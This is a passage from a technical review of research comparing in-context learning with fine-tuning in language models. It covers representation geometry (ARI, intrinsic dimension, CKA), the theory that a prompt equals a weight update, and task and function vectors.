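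The clustering threshold, which sets how far a peak must rise above its surroundings, also matters, although less for subjects than for answers. When Doimo and colleagues varied it, the subject ARI stayed between 0.72 and 0.82 with five demonstrations and never exceeded 0.35 with fine-tuning. For answer letters, they report that moving the threshold by 2.1 changed the ARI by about 0.3, more than the gap between the two methods in Llama 3 8B. The general pattern recurred in a second collection of about 6,700 questions from other sources. Five demonstrations again gave a subject ARI above 0.8, and fine-tuning gave the highest ARI with answers, at about 0.15.

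### Disagreement over intrinsic dimension

The finding that fine-tuning produces the highest intrinsic dimension has not held up as well. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) found the opposite across four models and eight datasets, including MMLU. Prompts with five or more demonstrations produced a higher intrinsic dimension than LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning left the intrinsic dimension close to its level without demonstrations.

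Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting were less evenly matched in accuracy in this study. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 67.6 per cent after fine-tuning and 43.1 per cent with ten demonstrations. But on MMLU the averages were 54.2 and 53.1 per cent, so unequal accuracy can't easily explain why the two studies disagree on MMLU.

The amount of training may partly explain this. Janapati and Ji made about 250 weight updates for the comparison, while Doimo and colleagues made about 540 to Llama 3 8B at twice the learning rate. When Janapati and Ji trained for longer in a separate experiment, intrinsic dimension usually rose in the later stages, and for Llama 3 8B on MMLU it rose throughout. Intrinsic dimension could therefore be below the few-shot level after light training and above it after heavy training.

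The choice of demonstrations may matter too. Janapati and Ji drew a new random set for each question, so the last token's vector could vary with the demonstrations as well as the question. That could add dimensions that Doimo and colleagues' small pools of demonstrations would not. Janapati and Ji also used a different estimator, which compares the distances to each point's first and second neighbours and so measures the cloud at a much finer scale.

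In few-shot prompting, Janapati and Ji tried up to 20 demonstrations and found that intrinsic dimension levelled off or fell after about 5 to 10. They suggest that the model identifies the task better with more demonstrations, which makes its representations of different inputs more alike. The plateau remained when they made sure that no two questions shared a demonstration.

### Where fine-tuning changes the model

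The studies agree more on where fine-tuning has its largest effect. Doimo and colleagues listed each question's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and calculated the share that stayed the same. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. In Llama 3 70B, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80. Fine-tuning therefore rearranged the questions more in the later layers than in the early ones.

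Janapati and Ji also saw larger changes in intrinsic dimension in later layers, even though they applied LoRA the same way to every layer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) updated all the weights of four models and found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, so LoRA is not the cause. They tested sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

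A later layer can change a lot because it receives the accumulated changes from all earlier layers. Li and colleagues therefore also estimated which components mattered for the task. They masked the informative words in each input, such as those expressing sentiment, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop in the correct answer's score. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The largest changes are therefore a poor guide to where the fine-tuned model performs the task.

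### The same examples for both methods

In the studies by Doimo and colleagues and by Janapati and Ji, fine-tuning used at least 1,000 task-specific examples, whereas a prompt contained at most 20. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* by giving Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as training data, with up to 200 examples for each of two labels.

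In the artificial task, each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, treated as a point on a plane. A straight line separated the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". The researchers could move the line and test the model on all 10,000 possible inputs. Demonstrations and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy on the full set, but the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability to the label it chose.

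Researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of every pair of inputs at each layer. Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning gave similar results in the early layers. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's vectors had collapsed into two groups pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. With few-shot prompting, the vectors for inputs with the same label still differed from one another.

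Several checks suggest that this collapse is more than a side effect of the training setup. It also occurred in Qwen3 8B, and it persisted with the output layer's weights frozen. LoRA weakened it, but the result still looked much more like full fine-tuning than like few-shot prompting. The collapse appeared as performance improved and kept growing after performance levelled off, so longer training probably exaggerates the difference between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting.

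This supports the late-layer result in Llama 3 8B and makes the amount of data an unlikely explanation for it. The number of passes through the data still differed, but that difference is hard to remove because fine-tuning involves repeated updates.

Although the two methods reached similar accuracy, they led to different errors as well as different representations. With demonstrations, the model tended to place the boundary nearer the diagonal, as if it were partly judging which of the two numbers was larger. This tendency was weaker with fine-tuning. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the labels, the model continued the pattern, so it gave every new input the same label. Confavreux and colleagues note that they did not show that the different representations caused the different errors.

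An earlier paper, *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning* (Duan, Tang and colleagues, 2023), emphasised similarity. It reported that demonstrations change a model's hidden states as if the model had been fine-tuned on them, although how closely the changes matched depended on which demonstrations were used. The results are compatible if both methods move the representations in a similar overall direction but arrange individual inputs differently. *IA2* (2025) also starts from a mismatch between the two methods, and is a method for improving fine-tuning by bringing its activations closer to those of in-context learning.

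### How far prompts and fine-tuning move representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of representations with a single number. Its linear version works as follows:

1. Run the same inputs through both models and subtract the average vector from each model's set.
2. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs.
3. Treat each table as one long vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the two.

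CKA is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale. Suppose each representation is a single number, and a model gives −1, 0 and 1 for three inputs. A second model that gives −2, 0 and 2 has a CKA of 1 with the first, because its values are only doubled. A third model that gives −1, −1 and 2 has a CKA of 0.75 with the first. Rotating all the vectors together also leaves CKA unchanged.

Measured by CKA, the effect of fine-tuning varies with the task. *SliceFine* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning with updates of rank 1 to 7. On two tasks that test whether sentences or questions mean the same thing, the final layer stayed close to the original even at the higher ranks. On sentiment and grammar tasks, CKA fell as the rank rose, especially in the upper layers.

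Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used CKA to compare fine-tuning with prompting. They specialised Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 14B in six kinds of content: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. For each kind, they made a prompted and a fine-tuned version of each model. Each prompted version had a short instruction, such as "You are an expert in spatial and visual processing", followed by what to focus on. Each fine-tuned version had a LoRA update trained on about 15,000 to 55,000 examples. They ran the same stories through every version.

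Fine-tuning moved the six versions 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than prompting did, and the separation grew with depth. This held for all three models and both story collections. Distance is measured as 1 minus the average CKA between pairs of versions.

These were instructions rather than demonstrations, and a short instruction contains far less material than thousands of training examples. CKA may also underestimate the instructions' effect, because it subtracts the average vector and so ignores any change that adds the same vector to every input's representation. That kind of change was the largest part of an instruction's effect in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments. Six versions could therefore behave differently because of their instructions and still have pairwise CKA close to 1.

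Greater separation between a model's versions did not mean more useful specialisation either. Sourati and colleagues tested how well each version's representations predicted activity in the matching brain region of people who had heard or read the same text, and found neither method consistently better. Fine-tuned models whose six versions differed more in their predictions of brain activity tended to match the brain regions less well. Fine-tuning on text with altered spelling or style also separated a model's versions more than the instructions did, but did not give them the same match to brain regions.

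### Convergence in Llama 3 70B

The sharp late-layer contrast between the methods in Llama 3 8B almost disappeared in the largest Llama 3 model that Doimo and colleagues tested, which is the strongest evidence against a fixed difference between them. In the larger model's late layers, the ARI between clusters and answers was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and between 0.35 and 0.40 with demonstrations. With demonstrations, five large clusters held about 80 per cent of the questions between layers 40 and 77, and in four of those clusters more than 90 per cent of the questions had the same answer letter.

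The early layers did not converge in the same way. Five demonstrations still raised the ARI with subjects to 0.72 in Llama 3 70B, and fine-tuning still left the first half of the network similar to the original model. The shared text in the demonstrations could explain some of this remaining difference.

Doimo and colleagues attribute the late convergence to larger size and higher accuracy. Size alone is not enough, because Llama 2 70B showed the same tendency to a lesser extent. With five demonstrations, its accuracy was 68.8 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for Llama 3 70B, so the more accurate model also converged more. But the two models also differ in pretraining, which could affect both accuracy and geometry.

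High accuracy allows clusters to match the correct answers more closely, but it doesn't guarantee that such clusters will form. Without demonstrations, Llama 3 70B answered 75.0 per cent of questions correctly, but its late-layer ARI with the answers fell from 0.3 to 0.05. The fine-tuned Llama 3 8B reached an ARI of about 0.25 with an accuracy of only 64.8 per cent.

The model's confidence could explain both results. When the model is unsure, many vectors lie near the output layer's boundaries between the four letters, and the cloud has no clear gaps. As the model becomes more confident, the vectors move away from the boundaries and form separate peaks, even if the answers stay the same. Doimo and colleagues also propose this explanation, under which fine-tuning makes a smaller model more confident than demonstrations do, but no more accurate, while a stronger model can become just as confident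 from demonstrations alone.

Confavreux and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since fine-tuning raised confidence and collapsed the representations at similar accuracy. But their task was different, and Doimo and colleagues did not report testing confidence directly. A direct test would compare the clusters for questions that the two versions of Llama 3 8B answered with equal confidence. If the clusters still differed, confidence could not be the whole explanation.

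Larger models may also need less internal change during fine-tuning, which would limit how much the two methods could differ. Li and colleagues found that full fine-tuning altered attention patterns much less in Llama 2 7B than in Llama 3.2 1B. However, these two models come from different generations, and both are far smaller than 70 billion parameters.

The later studies do not show whether convergence is general. Confavreux and colleagues tested in-context learning in Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but compared representations under the two methods only in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The largest model that Sourati and colleagues fine-tuned had 14 billion parameters. The evidence for convergence therefore still comes from Llama 3 70B and, more weakly, Llama 2 70B, both on MMLU. Repeating the comparison across several sizes of one newer model family, and measuring confidence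 at each size, would help separate the effect of scale from that of pretraining.

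## The case that a prompt is equivalent to a weight update

In the comparisons above, the weight updates found by gradient descent arranged the model's representations differently from how demonstrations did. But for any single next-token prediction, in nearly all modern language models, there is another weight update that has exactly the same effect as the prompt, and a short formula gives it. This result grew out of an earlier, more specific proposal that attending to demonstrations amounts to a step of gradient descent on them.

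### Attention as a step of gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one attention layer can produce the same result as one gradient step. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so a head multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results.

Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a vector x with the rule "prediction = w · x". The weights w start at zero, and the error is half the sum of the squared differences between predictions and correct answers. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

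w = η (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + ...)

The prediction for a new input x is then

w · x = η (y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + ...)

Apart from the factor η, the right-hand side is the output of linear attention with x as the query, the example inputs as keys and their answers as values. For instance, suppose the examples are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 3, and η is 1. Gradient descent moves the weights from (0, 0) to (2, 3), so the prediction for (1, 1) is 5. Linear attention gives the same prediction without changing any weights, by computing 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5.

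One step is rarely enough to learn a task completely. If the second example were (1, 1) with answer 5, which fits the same rule, the step would give weights of (7, 5) instead of (2, 3). Several smaller steps would get closer to (2, 3), and von Oswald and colleagues found that additional attention layers can act as additional steps.

They also tested whether training produces such layers by training linear-attention models on a stream of regression tasks, each with ten examples and its own random rule. A trained single layer had the same error as one gradient step and made almost identical predictions, even when the inputs were on a different scale from those in training. Blending the trained weights with the hand-built ones did not change the error. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) likewise derived that, for random regression tasks, the best single gradient step has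 exactly the same expected error as one layer of linear attention with an optimised step size.

These results are all for small models trained only on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results for linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to language models. Without softmax, attention to a set of tokens is the same as multiplying the query q by a matrix. The matrix is a sum with one term per token, the product of its value and its key. The sentence's own tokens contribute one such matrix, W₀, and the demonstrations contribute another, ΔW:

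attention output ≈ (W₀ + ΔW) q

On this reading, the demonstrations update the weights that the model would have used without them. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to the weights, each combining an error signal with an input. In ΔW, the values take the place of the error signals. This is only an analogy, because the derivation doesn't require the values to measure errors on the task. The formula is also approximate, because Dai and colleagues dropped the softmax to simplify the analysis.

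They then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification datasets. Both methods used the same examples, at most 32, in the same order. Fine-tuning used each example once and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. In-context learning corrected most of the errors that fine-tuning corrected, 86 per cent in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger. The two methods shifted the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosines of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random shifts.

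The overlap in correct answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because demonstrations worked much better than this light fine-tuning. On the film-review dataset SST-2, the smaller model reached 92.7 per cent accuracy with demonstrations and 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning. A method that gets nearly every answer right will also get most of the answers that another method gets right, even if the two work differently. The cosines are a more direct comparison, but later work found serious problems with them.

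### An exact update for one prediction

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for an approximation. Its theorem holds for ordinary softmax attention and places the update in the MLP rather than in the attention layer.

Let Y be the part of the prompt to remove, such as an instruction or a set of demonstrations. For the current token, let a be the attention output without Y, and let δ be the shift that Y causes, so that the output with Y is a + δ. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. To get the same result without Y, we need a change M to the weights such that

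(W + M) a = W (a + δ)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves Ma = Wδ. One solution is

M = (Wδ) aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, so (Wδ)aᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W. Multiplying the solution by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. The MLP's first multiplication therefore gives exactly the result it would have given with the prompt, so the MLP's output is the same too.

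The matrix M has rank 1, so its output always lies along one direction, that of Wδ. Of all the matrices that satisfy the condition, M has the smallest sum of squared entries. The formula fails only if a is zero.

If W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and δ = (0, 1), then the first multiplication with the prompt gives (1, 1). The formula gives a patch M with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W + M by a also gives (1, 1).

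The same patch does nothing to a query whose attention output is (0, 1), because M times (0, 1) is (0, 0). In general, the patch doesn't change the output for any vector at right angles to a, which is why Dherin and colleagues describe the update as conservative. But a prompt usually affects more than one query. If Y shifts the second query by (0, 1) as well, the prompted model computes (0, 2) while the patched model still computes (0, 1). The second query needs its own patch, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1).

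### Whole models

In a real transformer, each part of a layer adds its result to the running vector, so the attention output also bypasses the MLP. Correcting the MLP's input is therefore not enough. Dherin and colleagues restore the missing δ by adding it to the MLP's final bias, a vector of constants that the layer adds to its output. In a model with many layers, they patch each layer in order, starting with the first, so that the token leaves it with the same vector as under the prompt.

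The formulas held in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Across 100 test tasks, the patched model without the context matched the original model with it to about 10⁻⁶ at every layer, a difference small enough to be rounding error. This confirms that the formulas remain accurate under finite-precision arithmetic in a deep network. The test could not show how the model learns, because the formulas hold for any weights.

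*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the update to other token positions and layers, but left models trained on language to future work. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended it to such models, including Gemma and Llama. Their MLPs multiply the input by two matrices instead of one, so Goldwaser and colleagues give each of these matrices its own rank-1 patch. Because the models also have no bias that could hold δ, the researchers absorb it into the MLP's last matrix in Llama, and into a set of scale factors that multiply the MLP's output in Gemma.

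Their general condition requires some weights that can compensate for any change in the MLP's input and others that can produce any change in its output. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, also meet this condition. A layer that rescales the MLP's output to a fixed size and has no adjustable scale factors would fail it, but Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real architecture with such a layer.

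In one test, researchers prompted Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They also ran a patched copy without the prompt, recalculating its weights before each new token to absorb the prompt and everything generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token at every step. With less precise 16-bit numbers, they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, because the formula for Gemma's weight update divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the update restored full agreement. The method also worked for other prompts, for images in Gemma 3 4B and for Falcon 7B.

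This is much stronger than the original gradient-descent proposal because it doesn't require simplified attention, special training or a particular kind of prompt. It also covers instructions as well as demonstrations.

### One update for every query

Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to all inputs, but the patch that exactly reproduces a prompt's effect differs for each token, and calculating it requires running the model with the prompt first. A fixed patch that replaces the prompt for every query would be closer to fine-tuning.

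Whether a fixed change to W can match the prompt for every query depends on how the shift δ varies with a. Suppose the prompt in the two-dimensional example shifts every attention output by (0, 1). A patch with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) then works when a is (1, 0) or (0, 1), but when a is (1, 1) it adds (0, 2) instead of (0, 1). No matrix can fit all three queries, because its effect on (1, 1) must be the sum of its effects on (1, 0) and (0, 1). A fixed bias would work here, because the prompt adds (0, 1) to every result. If δ were instead a fixed matrix times a, a fixed change to W would be exact.

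Softmax attention generally gives neither pattern. Suppose a head can attend to one demonstration token, with key 1 and value 1, and to one token of the sentence itself, with key 0 and value 0. For queries of 0, 2 and 4, linear attention returns 0, 2 and 4, which is the query multiplied by a fixed weight. Softmax attention returns 0.5, 0.88 and 0.98. Chlon and Huang give an exact formula for this dependence, in which attention to a context equals a weight update whose step sizes change with the query. A fixed update has to use the same step sizes for every query. Demonstrations also reduce the attention on the sentence's own tokens, which the linear formula doesn't capture because it only adds ΔW.

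An approximate fixed patch may still be good enough. Dherin and colleagues calculate the exact patch for each of many queries and find the single matrix with the smallest total squared error. For the three queries above, that matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2/3, 2/3). It adds 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33 to the second number, while the prompt adds 1 each time.

They tested such patches in a one-layer transformer trained on regression, fitting each patch to between 1 and 100 queries. Patches fitted to few queries worked badly on others, but as the number grew, the patched model's output on 100 unseen queries approached that of the model with the full context. Only the unseen queries are informative, because a large matrix can fit many queries exactly. If each query is a vector of 4,096 numbers, one matrix can fit up to 4,096 queries, as long as no query's vector is a linear combination of the others.

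Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tried fixed patches in Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model on the same examples with and without a prompt. At each layer they averaged the shifts to get one vector, fitted one matrix by least squares, and added both to the model. They then tested the patched model without the prompt:

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
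|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |
| The same, with differently worded questions | Not reported | 42.7% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning, and the others measure accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues also made a patch from an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced the share of toxic text from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, about as much as the instruction did, but its rewrites were somewhat less similar in meaning to the reference versions than the instruction's were.

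Most of these patches needed only five or ten examples, so a fixed update can carry a simple instruction. The arithmetic result is slightly inflated because it is the best score from ten rounds of fitting, on test sets of 20 items. The method's main weakness appeared with the dictionary. Rewording the question made no difference with up to two entries, but it cut accuracy from 100 to 83.3 per cent with four entries and by more than half with 32. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to particular wordings. Attention can search a dictionary in the prompt, whereas a fixed patch has to respond correctly to vectors unlike those used to fit it. The difficulty isn't limited to new information, since Gemma already knew most of the capitals.

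Researchers also use the averaged shift as a steering vector, which they add to a model's representations to change its behaviour. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, this kind of change explained the largest part of an instruction's effect. Instructions may therefore be the prompts closest to a fixed update, if they shift most inputs in a similar way. A single added vector can't reproduce the way demonstrations reshape the clouds.

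### Whether the update is a learning step

The exact patch changes with each token added to the prompt, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a step of gradient descent on some loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If this loss measured errors on the task, the prompt would teach the model in the same sense that fine-tuning does.

They concede, however, that the gradient-descent form is a matter of algebra. Any sequence of changes can be written that way. Suppose a weight goes from 3 to 7 and then to 4. Gradient descent with step size 1 produces these values if the loss is −4w for the first step and 3w for the second. But we chose those losses to fit the changes, so calling the sequence gradient descent doesn't explain them. The proposition does show that the token's additional effect on the attention output drives each step, so a token with no such effect leaves the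 patch unchanged.

With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, Dherin and colleagues do recover one gradient step on a task-related loss, the squared error, in agreement with von Oswald and colleagues. For softmax attention, they rely on an experiment that compares the implicit patch in a one-layer transformer trained on regression with ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on the same examples. The two updates reduced the test error similarly and remained closely aligned in direction.

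The algebra alone doesn't explain that result, because an arbitrary patch would have no reason to point in the same direction as a fine-tuning update. But agreement was most likely in this setting, because the model had one layer, each input had only two numbers, and the model was trained only to learn regression from context. The experiments on Gemma and Falcon compared outputs with and without the prompt, but they didn't compare the patch's direction with that of a fine-tuning update.

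In another test, Dherin and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the context in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Each additional example changed the patch less and less with attention, but the changes never settled with the recurrent network. They suggest this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning.

The comparison also shows a limit of the theorem. An exact patch exists for both the network that learns well and the one that learns badly. One also exists for a model with random weights, and for a prompt that contains no task. The existence of a patch is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything from its prompt. That evidence has to come from the patch's properties, such as whether it settles and whether it resembles a fine-tuning update.

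### Tests in pretrained language models

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined Dai and colleagues' similarity scores and found that part of the similarity came from the measure itself, which rescales each attention output to length 1 before calculating the shifts. Suppose the output without demonstrations is (1, 0, 0). Demonstrations add (0, 1.73, 0) and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, 1.73). These shifts are at right angles, so their similarity should be 0. After rescaling, they become (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.25. Both of Dai and colleagues' averages are below that value. When Deutch and colleagues omitted the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

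They also calculated the scores for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows between the effects of demonstrations and fine-tuning must have another cause. On the five datasets tested, the average similarity of the shifts in attention output was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, although the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets. Only the second measure supports the gradient-descent account, and that support is weak.

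Deutch and colleagues suggest that the poor match is due to what they call layer causality. When a model reads demonstrations, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the update to an early layer depends on all the layers after it, because the error at the final output travels backwards through the network.

To test this explanation, Deutch and colleagues changed the fine-tuning procedure so that each layer made its own prediction through the model's output layer, and only the error of that prediction changed the layer's weights. Across six datasets, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of the changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. Both are still low, and they acknowledge that the improvement may have irrelevant causes. The exact patches respect layer causality, because each layer's patch depends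 only on the token's vector as it enters that layer and on attention to the prompt.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights can simulate gradient descent from the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text do so. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction establishes the first claim, but they trained their models on the same kind of task they tested them on, whereas language models are pretrained on ordinary text.

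Shen and colleagues then looked for signs of the construction in LLaMA 7B. In a model of that size, the construction would require more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are far less sparse. This test is weak because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, only certain products of the matrices have to match, so much denser matrices could perform the same calculation.

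The order of examples provides a better argument. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B eight AG News demonstrations in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied considerably more than they did after fine-tuning, even with versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order.

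They also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. The lists for prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than the lists for the same demonstrations in two different orders. But the lists for two versions of the model fine-tuned with different settings also overlapped little, so a low overlap doesn't show that prompting differs from fine-tuning in general. The fine-tuning also made 200 passes over at most eight examples, which a prompt couldn't plausibly imitate. After training on eight AG News examples, the model classified 42 per cent of test items correctly, compared with 69 per cent after training on 512.

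Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. Their results count against its simplest versions, in which demonstrations act like standard fine-tuning of the whole model or of one obvious part. The results don't count against Dherin and colleagues' theorem, because Shen and colleagues define equivalence as one set of updated weights that works for every test input, while the theorem allows a new patch for each token. The patch also changes with the order of the demonstrations, because the order affects δ.

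### Equal outputs and the model's own computation

The theorem guarantees that two computations give the same output for one token, but the prompted model performs only one of them. Dherin and colleagues call their updates implicit because no hardware applies the patch and the prompted model never calculates δ as a separate quantity. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say that the equivalence does not show that transformers carry out this learning algorithm.

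Infinitely many patches to the weights reproduce the same output, and Goldwaser and colleagues chose theirs because it is small, rank-1 and spread across the layers. In principle, they could have put the whole change into the final layer and left the earlier layers to process the sentence as if there were no prompt, but this was numerically unreliable in practice. We can't tell from equal outputs alone which of these patches is closer to the prompted model.

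Patching every layer gives a closer match, because the current token then has the same representation at the end of each layer as it would under the prompt. Any geometric measurement of those vectors would give the same result for the prompted and patched models. The theorem is compatible with the differences that Doimo and colleagues found between demonstrations and fine-tuning, because gradient descent chose their LoRA updates to reduce errors on the answers. *IA2*, by contrast, is designed to match a prompt's activations.

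Even if the prompted and patched models had matching representations, they would differ causally. In the prompted model, attention brings task information from the prompt's keys and values to the current token, while in the patched model that information is in the MLP weights. Blocking attention to the demonstrations would remove their effect in the prompted model but do nothing in the patched model, which has no demonstrations to attend to.

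## The case that both methods select abilities the model already has

A weight update can exactly replace a prompt, but this doesn't explain where the model's ability to do the task comes from. One view is that it comes almost entirely from pretraining. On this view, a model can already translate, form plurals and recall capital cities, and a prompt or light fine-tuning only determines which of these it does next.

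Researchers can test this view by intervening in the model. If the view is right, a small signal should be able to replace a long prompt, because the signal only has to identify the task. A fine-tuned model should work mostly through components that did the same job before fine-tuning. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the original should also make the original behave as if it had been fine-tuned, without changing its weights.

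### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model first works out a rule from the demonstrations and then applies it to the new input. Their procedure separates the two stages:

1. Give the model demonstrations followed by a dummy input, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the vector of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
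3. Run the model on a new input without any demonstrations, such as "Corn →".
4. At the same layer, replace the arrow's vector with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

If the model answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the task vector, because the second run contains no demonstrations. The dummy input keeps the answer for corn out of the vector.

Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without demonstrations or a task vector, the models reached 10 to 20 per cent.

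Hendel and colleagues also gave LLaMA demonstrations of one task, such as finding the next letter of the alphabet, and inserted the task vector for another, such as converting a letter to upper case. The model performed the second task correctly 77 per cent of the time with this pair, and 78 and 95 per cent of the time with two other pairs. The later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, so the model apparently relied much more on the vector than on them.

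These were simple tasks with one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model forms or uses the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, but describes the mechanism as still poorly understood.

### Function vectors

A task vector contains everything the model has stored at the arrow by that layer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task information there. For each head, they took its average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on demonstrations with shuffled labels, which no longer show a consistent rule, and replaced that one head's output with its average from the intact prompts:

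effect of the head = probability of the correct answer with the replacement − probability without it

If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 as the opposite of "clean" after shuffled demonstrations, and 0.18 after the replacement, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.08. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over prompts and tasks and kept the 10 heads with the highest averages, out of 448 in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs. They added it to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the model.

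| Model | Input | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | New input alone | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | New input alone | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Demonstrations with shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with different words in place of x, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 0.3 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent of the time with it.

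The antonym vector is the same for every word and works on words that Todd and colleagues did not use to build it, so the antonyms must come from the model's weights. The vector also can't work by shifting one word's representation onto another's, because the same shift would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding the vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it starts a computation that later layers carry out.

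This is good evidence that a prompt can select an existing ability, but not that prompts do nothing else. Todd and colleagues counted only the inputs that a model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, and a model would have learned most of their tasks in pretraining.

### Removing the heads

If function vectors matter in ordinary few-shot prompting, removing the heads that produce them should make it less accurate. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads, which find and copy tokens from earlier in the text. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and removed heads by replacing each head's output with an average. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy.

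The two kinds of head were mostly distinct. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads of each kind had none in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But heads that ranked high on one measure also tended to rank high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test and spared the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size.

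This seems to contradict the earlier result that few-shot accuracy collapsed without induction heads, but that test switched off a tenth of all heads, which could include function-vector heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, which protected no heads from removal, removing either kind had increasingly similar effects as they removed more heads. The tasks also differed. In sentence classification, the right label usually appears somewhere in the demonstrations, so copying helps. When the task is to name the capital of Egypt, "Cairo" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to supply it.

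Checkpoints saved during training show that many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction.

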